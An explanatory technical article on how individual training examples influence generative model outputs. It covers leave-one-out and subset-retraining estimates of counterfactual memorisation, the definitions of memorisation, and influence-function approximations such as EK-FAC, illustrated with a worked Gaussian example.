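# How individual training examples influence the outputs of generative models, and which examples are memorised

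## What it means for a training example to influence an output

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or other data resembling the examples it was trained on. It learns patterns from those examples instead of following hand-written rules for what a sentence or a face looks like. The training collection for a commercial image generator can contain about a billion pictures. Training data attribution starts from one output and estimates how much each training example contributed to it. The output being studied, together with any prompt that led to it, is called the query.

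People want estimates of influence for different reasons. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes artists who want credit and policymakers who want a way to assign responsibility. In the same article, the law professor James Grimmelmann says that attribution, if it worked, would let a court determine whether a generated picture resembles a protected one through copying or by coincidence. Privacy is another reason, because models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) discusses this risk alongside copyright. Attribution could also support a market in which data owners are paid according to what their data contributed. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can use it to diagnose failures, such as a model's tendency to state falsehoods.

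### How a model takes in its examples

A model's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Large models have billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the training examples. For each parameter, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step uses the gradient, usually computed from a small batch of examples, to adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. Developers often save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

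A training example influences a model through a series of small changes to its parameters, which combine with the changes from all the other examples. The finished parameters don't record which example caused which change, so attribution, or tracing an output back to particular training examples, is a research problem.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*). This product falls quickly as the token probabilities drop. A 50-token passage comes out about 60% of the time if each token has probability 0.99, but less than once in a quadrillion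 attempts if each has probability 0.5. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of these token probabilities, averaged over tokens.

Diffusion models are the dominant design for generating images. Training adds random noise to pictures and penalises the model for its errors in reconstructing the originals. To generate a new picture, the sampling procedure starts from pure noise and applies the model repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. A text prompt often guides this process.

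### Influence as a difference between two models

The influence of a training example is the difference in behaviour between a model trained with it and a model trained identically but without it. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, apply this definition directly. They give both models the same prompt and random noise, and check whether the image changes.

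The training data removed can be a single image or text, or a larger group. Dai and Gifford refer to units of training data, which can be one photograph, every photograph of one person, or the complete works of one artist. The choice of unit matters because an artist's works may together influence an output even if removing any single painting would make no difference to it.

In symbols, let $D$ be the training data, $z$ a training unit, $q$ the query, and $B$ some number measured on the query, such as its log-probability under the model. Then

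$$\text{influence}(z \to q) = B(q \mid D) - B(q \mid D \text{ without } z).$$

A positive value means that the unit supports the output, and a negative value that the unit works against it. When the query is the training example itself, the quantity is its self-influence. Carrying out the definition literally, by training again from scratch without $z$, is leave-one-out retraining. (Two runs on identical data also differ by chance, so in practice an experimenter has to average over several.)

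The choice of $B$ can change how training examples rank by influence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, trained a simple classifier on small pictures of clothing, a case easy enough to compute influence exactly. Ranking the training examples by their influence on the query's loss gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their influence on its logit, the raw score behind the predicted probability. Giving an example extra weight instead of removing it also changed the order. These differences came from the choice of measurement and intervention, not from approximation error, so a claim that one example influenced an output "most" is incomplete without both.

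### An example worked by hand

A model with one parameter is enough to show how influence behaves. The training points are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, and the model is a bell curve (a Gaussian) with its variance fixed at 1, so training can only change the mean $m$. The log-density at a point $x$, which measures how readily the model generates values near $x$, is $-(x-m)^2/2$ plus a constant. The loss is the negative average log-density over the training points. Starting from $m = 0$, gradient descent with a step size of one half moves $m$ to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and converges to 4, the average of the training points.

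If we leave out 14 and train again, the mean falls to 1.5. The log-density at 14 falls by 28.125, from $-10^2/2 = -50$ to $-12.5^2/2 = -78.125$. This drop is the self-influence of 14, and it makes the model over a trillion times less likely to generate something close to 14. At 4, the likeliest output under the full model, the log-density falls by 3.125, from 0 to $-2.5^2/2$. Leaving out 2 instead has a much smaller effect on the model. The mean moves to 4.5, and the log-density at 2 falls by 1.125, from $-2$ to $-3.125$.

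| Point left out | Mean of the other four | Self-influence | Influence on the output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4.75 | 2.531 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 0.281 | 0.031 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 28.125 | 3.125 |

For a point at distance $d$ from the mean of these five, the self-influence is $9d^2/32$, so 14, which is ten units from the mean, scores 25 times as high as 2, which is two units away. Outliers score high because no other example in the data can replace them. The 2026 paper *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* gives a hypothetical example of the same effect in a classifier, a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model can fit that label if the photograph is in its training set, but would never predict it otherwise.

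A high self-influence score does not show whether an outlier is worth having in the training data. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a review of work on memorisation, note that during training a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a good example of something rare. Both have high self-influence, but only the good example helps the model with new cases.

The measure used here, a difference in log-density, comes from *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (van den Burg and Williams, 2021), which also warns against taking the bell curve too literally. The bell curve has a single parameter, so it can accommodate 14 only by shifting everything else. A neural network can place a little extra density around one isolated example and leave the rest of its outputs mostly unchanged. In the paper's experiments, the highly memorised examples were not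 always outliers.

### Influence and resemblance

Looking for the training example most like an output is an unreliable way to trace what influenced it. In the table above, the training point nearest to the output 4 is 3, which has the least influence on it of all five. The farthest point, 14, has exactly a hundred times as much influence as 3.

In real models, too, an output can resemble a training example without depending on it. Dai and Gifford trained an image model on 50,000 artworks, generated a picture, and found that its nearest neighbour in the training set was *View of Castel Gandolfo*, by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. They then removed the influence of everything by Jones and generated the picture again from the same noise. It hardly changed, so Jones's paintings had not been necessary for the likeness. An output may also depend on a particular example without copying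 anything recognisable.

For text, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, measured how often similar documents are also influential. They ranked 100,000 training documents for each of 100 queries, once by word overlap and once by estimated influence. For the language model OLMo2-1B, the top 100 documents in the two rankings had 11% in common. Unrelated rankings would share about 0.1%, so similarity is a useful clue to influence but far from a substitute for it. Some of the disagreement may come from the influence estimates, which were approximations. A cruder approximation agreed with word overlap on only 1%.

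A document can raise the probability of a correct answer without containing it, for example by teaching the model the form such answers take. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that keyword search beat the best gradient-based method at retrieving documents that state a given fact, and that documents that don't state the fact can still influence the prediction. Keyword search is therefore probably the better way to find a citation, but explaining why the model produced an answer requires knowing how the output would have changed without a given document in the training data.

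### Three meanings of memorisation

Influence becomes most interesting when an output reproduces its source, and researchers use the word "memorisation" for at least three different things.

A training sequence counts as extractably memorised if a language model, given the beginning of the sequence (often 50 tokens), continues it word for word. Many papers call this "discoverable" memorisation and keep "extractable" for cases where an outsider could find a working prompt without the training data. Counterfactual memorisation, also called self-influence, is how much better models do on an example when it was in their training set than when it was not, averaged over many models. In a third sense, used mostly for image models, a training image counts as memorised if the model generates a near-copy of it, meaning a picture within a chosen distance, measured on the pixels or on features that another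 network computes.

An example can be extractable yet have little counterfactual memorisation, and this is clearest when text is repeated. If a standard legal notice appears in a thousand documents, a model may well recite it, which makes it extractable. But removing one copy would change almost nothing, so the notice's counterfactual memorisation is close to zero. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that among news articles with near-duplicates, the counterfactual score fell as the number of duplicates rose (correlation −0.39), whereas studies of word-for-word reproduction find that repetition increases reproduction.

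Predictable text causes a different disagreement, because a model can complete "the capital of France is" without having stored any particular document. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on passages from entries newer than that data, which it could not have memorised. It exactly completed 7.54% of the 10-token endings from the training passages and 1.84% of those from the newer entries. The relative gap was wider with 50-token endings (0.74% and 0.04%), which is a good reason to prefer long endings.

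A model can also contain information without outputting it. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author, too recent for Llama 3.1 70B to have trained on. The model gave passages covering 68.5% of the novel higher probabilities than anything in the later book, which is strong evidence that it had memorised them. But passages covering only 12.3% of the novel were likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues would now reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for text that passes both tests.

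Near-copy tests can miss memorised images. Van den Burg and Williams point out that shifting an image by a few pixels can defeat a pixel-by-pixel comparison. Finding no near-copies in a sample of outputs also does not show that the model has memorised nothing, because a memorised image may not have appeared in the sample.

### Three rankings

Asking which training examples matter most for memorisation could mean asking which ones the model has memorised most strongly, which ones most help it reproduce a particular memorised passage or picture, or which ones most raise its overall rate of memorisation by being in the training data.

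The first two lists already differ for the five points. The point 14 has by far the highest self-influence. But when the query is the output 1, leaving out 14 moves the mean closer to 1 and raises the log-density there by 4.375, so the most memorised point has a negative influence on this output. The most helpful point is 0, with an influence of 3.5, compared with 2.531 for the training point 1, which is identical to the query. Zhang and colleagues found a looser version of this pattern in language models. Training texts with a large influence on some other text generally had high memorisation scores, but plenty of texts with high scores had little influence on any other text.

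The overall rate is harder to predict, because removing an example changes the self-influence of all the others. In the five-point set, 3 has a self-influence of 0.281. Removing 14 leaves 3 at the edge of the remaining data and raises its self-influence to 0.875. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on image classifiers, using an attack that guesses whether a given picture was in the training set. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the attack identified 1.5% of the training pictures. The 5,000 most exposed pictures accounted for so many of these that deleting them should have reduced the figure to 0.1%. After retraining without them, it was 0.6%, because other pictures had become exposed. Deleting 5,000 random pictures had almost no effect, which rules out the smaller training set as the explanation.

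This is only a partial failure, because the rate fell by more than half. The average self-influence of the four points that remain without 14 also falls, from 2.11 to 0.49, even though that of 3 triples. Results from generative models are also somewhat encouraging. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), removing the ten most memorised images from a training set of 1,024 lowered the retrained model's memorisation rate. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) reduced the rate far more by removing high-risk sequences than by removing random ones. But all of these experiments removed a group of examples at once. They support using the first list to choose what to delete, but they don't show how much any one example adds to the overall rate.

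### Why nobody retrains once per example

Measuring the exact influence of every training unit requires training one additional model per unit, and more if the runs are repeated to average out chance. Dai and Gifford did this for two sets of handwritten digits, one of 256 images and one of 1,024, and had to train 1,282 models. For a million documents and a model that trains in a day, the same procedure would take more than 2,700 years of computing.

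Approximations reduce the computation needed, but often not by enough. One standard method uses gradients and the curvature of the loss instead of retraining, but Anders and colleagues report that a single query against 100,000 documents still took about an hour on 16 graphics processors. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that an accurate method for images needed two hours per query on a training set of similar size. Image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents a picture, which is unlikely to cover that much computation.

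The same retraining runs can also be used to estimate the influence of every example. If each run leaves out a random portion of the data, each model provides evidence about all the examples, both those it was trained on and those it wasn't. Usynin and colleagues say a good estimate takes several hundred to a few thousand runs, even for large datasets.

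## Measuring memorisation with 400 retrained language models

The method of using the same retraining runs for every training example comes from research on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. These classifiers usually fit 95% to 100% of their training labels, including plainly wrong ones, even when they do much worse on new pictures. Textbook theory treats this as a fault that good tuning should prevent, because fitting a wrong label doesn't help classify other pictures.

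### The long-tail account

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the most accurate classifiers have to memorise. The pictures in a category fall into subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare (the long tail), so a training set of $n$ pictures contains many that are the only example of their subpopulation. Memorising such a picture's label helps the classifier label new pictures if the subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all pictures, but not if it is far rarer. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a classifier that doesn't memorise the useless examples will also fail to memorise useful ones.

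Feldman also calculated how much a classifier's error rate rises if it doesn't fit these examples. Suppose there are 50,000 subpopulations, where the second is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 pictures, about 17% will be the only one from their subpopulation. A classifier that doesn't fit those pictures will have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% if there are ten equally common categories.

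Testing this on real pictures requires a memorisation score for every training example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that leave-one-out retraining would need millions of runs for 50,000 examples. They instead trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on the smaller CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the pictures. About 32% of the ImageNet pictures had scores of at least 0.3, meaning that including the picture in training raised the probability of its correct label by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these pictures lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

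Pairs of training and test pictures provide better evidence. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training picture had a large influence on the test picture. Retraining without those training pictures cut accuracy on the affected test pictures from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.54 points, and the affected pictures accounted for 2.38 of them. So memorising these examples helped almost only with a few similar pictures, as the long-tail account predicts. Some of the benefit is an artefact, though, because pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs.

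*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument by proposing that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. It is less clear whether any of this applies to generators as well as classifiers, and some evidence from diffusion models suggests it does not.

### The estimator

Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to language models. They draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, each containing the same fraction $r$ of the documents, and train a model $f_i$ on each. Let $M(f, x)$ be a measure of how well model $f$ predicts text $x$. The counterfactual memorisation of $x$ is then estimated as

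$$\widehat{\text{mem}}(x) = \underset{i:\, x \in S_i}{\text{mean}}\; M(f_i, x) \;-\; \underset{i:\, x \notin S_i}{\text{mean}}\; M(f_i, x).$$

Every document divides the same $m$ models in its own way, into those that trained on it and those that didn't. These models also yield influences. To estimate the influence of $x$ on some other text $x'$, keep the division by $x$ and measure performance on $x'$:

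$$\widehat{\text{infl}}(x \to x') = \underset{i:\, x \in S_i}{\text{mean}}\; M(f_i, x') \;-\; \underset{i:\, x \notin S_i}{\text{mean}}\; M(f_i, x').$$

The text $x'$ can come from anywhere, including another model's output, and no further training is necessary.

The bell curve example has only five points, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, so we can fit a curve to each of the ten possible pairs. The average log-density at 14 (leaving out the constant) is −19.7 for the four curves fitted to pairs that include 14, and −78.3 for the other six. The memorisation score of 14 is the difference, 58.6. At 1, the corresponding averages are −22.9 and −0.3, so the influence of 14 on the output 1 is −22.6.

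### Why one pair of models is not enough

The randomness of ordinary training masks the effect of a single document, so Zhang and colleagues rejected the obvious alternative of comparing two models whose training data differ by only one document.

Averaging over many models makes the estimate much less noisy. Suppose a document's score varies from model to model with standard deviation $\sigma$, for reasons unrelated to whether the document was in the training set. The difference between two models' scores then has a standard deviation of $1.41\sigma$. With 400 models trained on random quarters of the data, about 100 have trained on any given document and 300 haven't, and the difference between the two groups' average scores has a standard deviation of about $0.12\sigma$, a twelfth as much. *TRAP* (2026) points out that a single pair trained on a random split of the data gives an unbiased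 estimate, meaning that the errors would cancel out over many pairs. But the estimate from any one pair is affected by the randomness in both the split and the training.

To find out how many models a stable ranking needs, Zhang and colleagues divided their 400 models into separate groups, ranked the documents using each group alone, and compared the rankings. Rankings from groups of six models differed considerably. The rank correlation was levelling off near 1 by 96 models per group, but according to a caption in the same paper, convergence starts at 192, so 96 is an optimistic estimate. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, repeated the test with 1,000 models and found that the variation in individual scores became negligible at 500. Agreement between groups shows that a ranking is reproducible, but the groups could still all share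 the same error.

### Which texts score high

Zhang and colleagues ran the procedure on news articles (RealNews), web pages (C4) and English Wikipedia. They took about 2.1 million documents from each collection and trained 400 models with 112 million parameters, each on a random 25% of those documents. The measure $M$ was per-token accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is correct given the true preceding text.

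Each model made 60 passes over its data, although accuracy on new documents began to fall after about five. Large language models usually make far fewer passes. By the end, the RealNews models correctly predicted 47.6% of the tokens in their training documents and 31.1% in new ones. Feldman proved for classifiers that the average memorisation score equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy, and the same reasoning gives RealNews documents an average score of about 0.165.

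The highest scores went to text in unusual forms. A press notice entirely in capitals scored 0.65, and a recipe for pork and wonton soup scored 0.58, as did a document mixing English and Arabic. Reports of particular events came next, such as a story about a suspended Texas student, which scored 0.28. Articles that a website had generated from a template to announce new stock options, changing little but the company and the prices, were among the lowest, at about 0.036.

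Websites differed in the same way. The United Nations Digital Library, with its many multilingual documents, had high scores, as did a television listings site. Reuters, the largest source of news articles, scored low on average.

Scores peaked among documents of intermediate difficulty. The hardest documents, many of them badly formatted, scored low because even the models that had trained on them couldn't predict them. A low score can therefore mean that a text was easy to predict even for models that hadn't trained on it, or that no model learned it.

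### What duplicates do to the score

Repeated text gets low scores because of the sampling. If a document has one near-copy in the collection, a model trained without the document has a 75% chance of missing the copy too. With five copies, the chance of missing them all is 24%, and with ten it is under 6%. As the number of copies grows, more of the models trained without the document learn its text from the copies, which shrinks the difference between them and the models trained with it.

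Meeus and colleagues showed that self-influence can be a misleading measure of memorisation. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, 1,000 times on random halves of a set of 1,500 questions with answers. For 100 of the questions, the set contained the original answer and four altered copies, each with one token replaced. These records had an average self-influence of 0.495 (measured in loss), compared with 1.410 for records without copies. Yet the model reproduced their answers far more closely, with an average textual overlap of 0.363 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.070 for the unique records.

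Meeus and colleagues therefore recommend looking at all the influences on a text, not just its self-influence. The largest influence was on average nine times the second largest for unique records, but only 1.3 times for records with near-duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues repeated their measurements on a version of C4 that excluded the roughly 3% of documents a filter had identified as near-duplicates. The distribution of scores hardly changed, and high scores remained.

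### Influence on new and generated text

For most of the new documents that Zhang and colleagues tested, no single training document had an influence noticeably different from zero. The exceptions had one or a few strong sources. The largest influence in their published examples was 0.378, which a Reuters report about archaeologists in Israel had on an identical report whose web address began differently. The influence was 0.121 for two websites' versions of a story about a book by Pope Benedict XVI, and 0.036 for two separate reports of a turkey recall. Below 0.02, the paired documents had no visible connection.

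Documents with memorisation scores above 0.4 tended to have less influence on new text than documents with somewhat lower scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of the high-scoring documents are low-quality text from which a model learns nothing about other documents.

The strong pairs are a convincing check on the method, but an ordinary search for matching text would have found most of them. Zhang and colleagues expected larger models to show strong influence between documents that share meaning without sharing words, but their experiment doesn't test this.

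They also estimated influences on 24,576 articles generated by Grover, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on RealNews. The largest influences were about half as large as those on new documents. This may be because so few articles couldn't draw on many of the memorised documents. Grover had also trained on all of RealNews, so some of its sources may have been missing from the 2.1 million documents. A more basic difficulty is that the estimates show how a training document changes the small models' ability to predict Grover's article, while Grover might have depended on other documents to generate it.

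### High scores before overfitting

Van den Burg and Williams found high memorisation scores without overfitting, the stage at which a model keeps improving on its training data but not on new data. Their finding addresses the objection that memorisation after sixty passes over the data is just overfitting. They studied variational autoencoders, image models that compress a picture into a short code and learn to reconstruct it. These models assign a probability density to any picture, so the log-density score from the five-point example applies to them too.

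They divided the training pictures into ten parts and trained ten models, leaving out a different part each time. They repeated this for ten random divisions, which gave 100 models, and each picture was in the training data of 90 of them. The models and pictures were small enough that all the main results took about 200 hours on a desktop computer.

On a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, the highest memorisation scores were already large before any gap appeared between the training loss and the test loss, so stopping early would not have prevented the memorisation. With a smaller learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, no gap appeared. Even so, one image had a log-density of about −178 when it was absent from the training data and −97 when it was present. Training on this extreme outlier had raised its log-density to about the average for images of the same digit.

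These results are compatible with Feldman's theorem because the gap is an average over tens of thousands of pictures, so a few extreme scores barely change it. Smaller scores call for some caution because Van den Burg and Williams average the densities before taking logarithms, so the model that gives a picture the highest density dominates each average. The best of 90 models will usually give a higher density than the best of 10, even if training on the picture made no difference. This may explain part of the median score of 3.5 at the smaller learning rate, but a difference of about 80 looks too large to be explained this way.

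### Cost and the choice of subset size

Zhang and colleagues needed 1,200 training runs for this procedure, using models that were small even then. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters on random halves of large text collections. They wanted to test how well an attacker can tell whether a text was in the training data. Such sets of models are also useful for checking attribution methods that need less computation, as in the linear datamodelling score. But no one is likely to retrain a leading commercial model hundreds of times.

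To save time with classifiers, Feldman and Zhang trained one full network, then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 CIFAR-100 pictures with scores above 0.25, while full retraining had found 18,099. The earlier layers had trained on every picture, so most of the memorisation was already in them.

The fraction $r$ also affects the scores. According to *Datamodels* (2022), subsets of half the data use each model most efficiently, but larger subsets come closer to the true leave-one-out effect. In the five-point example, leave-one-out retraining gives 14 a score of 28.1 and 3 a score of 0.28. With pairs, the scores are 58.6 and 1.9. The order of the five points stays the same, but 14 scores about 30 times as high as 3 with pairs, compared with 100 times with leave-one-out retraining.

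A single example generally matters more when the training set is smaller. In experiments with artificial languages, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* that counterfactual memorisation fell as the training set grew. Training on 25% subsets therefore probably gave documents higher scores than training on the whole collection would have. Scores from studies with different subset sizes aren't directly comparable.

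### What the score is compared with

Ghosh and colleagues also object to the baseline. When a model trains without a particular text, its loss on that text first falls as it learns the language, then rises as it overfits to other texts. Counterfactual memorisation compares models trained with and without the text at the same point in training, so a late measurement counts this rise as memorisation. They propose contextual memorisation, which instead uses the lowest loss that the model trained without the text reached at any point. This measure never gives a higher score than the counterfactual one and never detects memorisation earlier in training.

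The objection applies to the 400 models, whose accuracy on new documents fell from about the fifth pass to the sixtieth. It is unclear how much of the average score of 0.165 comes from that decline. The decline may affect the ranking less than the scores, since every document's baseline comes from overfitted models.

Another limitation, as Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, is that averaging over runs, however many, measures only what a training procedure tends to memorise. A particular model may have memorised a document that most others trained the same way did not, which matters to anyone with a complaint about that model.

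Lesci and colleagues measure memorisation using saved checkpoints from a single model, without retraining. They measure how much the log-probability of a batch of documents changes from just before the model trains on them to a later checkpoint, then subtract the change over the same period for documents outside the training data. The difference is the batch's average memorisation, provided that both groups' log-probabilities would otherwise have changed in parallel. The method can't score an individual document.

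## Tracing the outputs of large language models with influence functions

An influence function estimates how leaving out one training example would change an output, using a single trained model without retraining it. It gives every document its own score, unlike the checkpoint method of Lesci and colleagues. Statisticians have used the technique since the 1970s to study how far one observation can shift an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced it to deep learning.

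### Deriving the formula

The derivation begins by changing an example's weight slightly instead of removing it. Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise $R(\theta)$, the average loss over $n$ training examples. Giving one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum to

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big[R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)\big].$$

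The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

We now differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon = 0$. The first term contributes $H \, d\hat\theta_\epsilon/d\epsilon$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The other term contributes $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$. Solving gives

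$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Leaving $z$ out takes away its weight of $1/n$, so $\epsilon = -1/n$ and the parameters shift by about $H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)/n$. Multiplying this shift by the query's gradient gives the approximate rise in the loss on the query $q$:

$$\text{influence}(z \to q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

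The training gradient describes how the example would change the parameters, and it is usually large for examples that the model fits badly. The query gradient describes which parameter changes affect this output. The inverse curvature accounts for how much the rest of the data limits those changes. Where the average loss is nearly flat, the other examples limit them little, so even a small training gradient can move the parameters a long way.

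Koh and Liang showed why the curvature term matters with a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the term out, every 7 in the training set appeared to help the classifier recognise a particular test image of a 7, but including it showed that many of those 7s made the image harder to recognise.

### The formula on five points

For the bell curve fitted to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, the mean $m$ is 4. The loss at $x$ is $(x-m)^2/2$ plus a constant, so its gradient is $m - x$ and its curvature is 1. The gradient at 14 is −10. The formula therefore predicts that leaving out 14 will raise the loss at 14 by $(-10)(-10)/5 = 20$. The exact increase is 28.125.

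Most of the gap arises because the formula underestimates the shift in the mean. It predicts a fall of 2, but the mean falls by 2.5. One fifth of the curvature comes from 14 and disappears when 14 is removed, so the mean moves further than the formula predicts. Using the correct shift would raise the estimate to $10 \times 2.5 = 25$. The other 3.125 is missing because the formula treats the loss at 14 as a straight line, while the true loss gets steeper as the mean moves away.

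All five self-influence estimates are 29% too low, so their order is correct. The formula does much worse on the output 4. The query gradient is zero because 4 is the model's most likely output, so the formula gives every training point an influence of zero, while the exact influences range from 0.031 to 3.125.

The error is much smaller for a single example in a large training set. For an outlier ten units from the mean of 1,000 points, the formula gives a self-influence of 0.1, and the exact value is 0.10015. Removing a large group can make the error large again because the parameters move further. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a second-order correction for groups, which brought the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models.

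Koh and Liang compared the formula's predictions with actual retraining on handwritten digits. They chose one test image that a linear classifier had misclassified, then retrained the classifier without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, leaving out one image at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. But the loss of a linear classifier has a single minimum, which training can reach.

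### What changes in a neural network

A large language model has no such single minimum, and its developers usually stop training before the loss has settled. The loss may be flat in some directions, in which case $H$ has no inverse, and it may curve downwards in others. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) replaces $H$ with the Gauss-Newton approximation $G$, which never has negative curvature. It also adds a small constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, so the inverse in the formula becomes $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

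With this replacement, the formula instead approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to give one example more or less weight, with a penalty for changing the parameters or the model's predictions on its training data. Training from scratch without the example could produce a different model. Grosse and colleagues expect their estimates to miss some of the effects an example can have during training, such as reorganising the model's internal representations. They checked their scores against the penalised adjustment because retraining models of this size would have taken too much computation.

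Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They blame errors in approximating the inverse curvature, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. Better approximations could help with the first two problems, but probably not the third. The query gradient is meant to identify the parameter changes that affect the output, but it is reliable only for small changes.

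### Approximating the inverse curvature

A model with $p$ parameters has a curvature matrix with $p^2$ entries. For 52 billion parameters, that is about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, which makes the matrix far too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix by using an iterative method to approximate the product of its inverse and one query gradient. The method can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and it has to start again for every query.

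Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which first ignores interactions between the model's layers, so that each layer has its own block of the curvature matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries.

For a single token, a layer's gradient is the product of two vectors: the layer's inputs and the sensitivity of the loss to each of the layer's outputs. If these vectors are statistically independent, the block factorises into one matrix for the inputs and another for the outputs. Each matrix has only a million entries in this example, and inverting the two separately gives the inverse of the whole block.

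The independence assumption is only roughly true, so EK-FAC adds a correction. It keeps the principal directions of the two small matrices but re-estimates the curvature along each direction from gradients computed on the data. This takes one number per weight, and damping adds $\lambda$ to each number.

Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of computation, but one fit can be reused for every query to the same model. In a test on a model with 810 million parameters, its scores matched the penalised adjustment about as well as the iterative method's did, and better than scores that ignored curvature. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the parameters, so the scores miss any influence that passes through the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

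### Narrowing and sharing the search

Influence functions also require comparing each query with the gradients of the training sequences. Computing these gradients for the whole corpus would cost about as much as the original training, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars, and the simplest procedure would repeat it for each query.

The first shortcut was to compute gradients only for the 10,000 training sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This keyword filter biases the results because it discards sequences that influence the query without using its vocabulary.

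The second was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many queries before discarding it. This requires holding all the query gradients in memory, so Grosse and colleagues compressed them with a low-rank approximation. A matrix of rank $c$ is a sum of $c$ products, each of one column and one row. At rank 32, a query's gradient for the layer with a million weights needs 64,000 numbers, and the compression barely changed the influence scores. This let them scan at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens each, or roughly 5 billion tokens. That was only a fraction of the training corpus, so they probably missed some sequences with stronger influence.

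### How concentrated the influence was

Grosse and colleagues studied four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Many of their queries came from conversations with an AI assistant built by Anthropic. The four models were smaller than the assistant's and had not gone through its later fine-tuning. The results therefore concern how the main training made such responses possible, and may not explain why the finished assistant gave them.

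Influence was concentrated in a small share of the training data, but no single sequence dominated. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this a crude measure because it ignores negative influences, which might cancel out much of the positive total.

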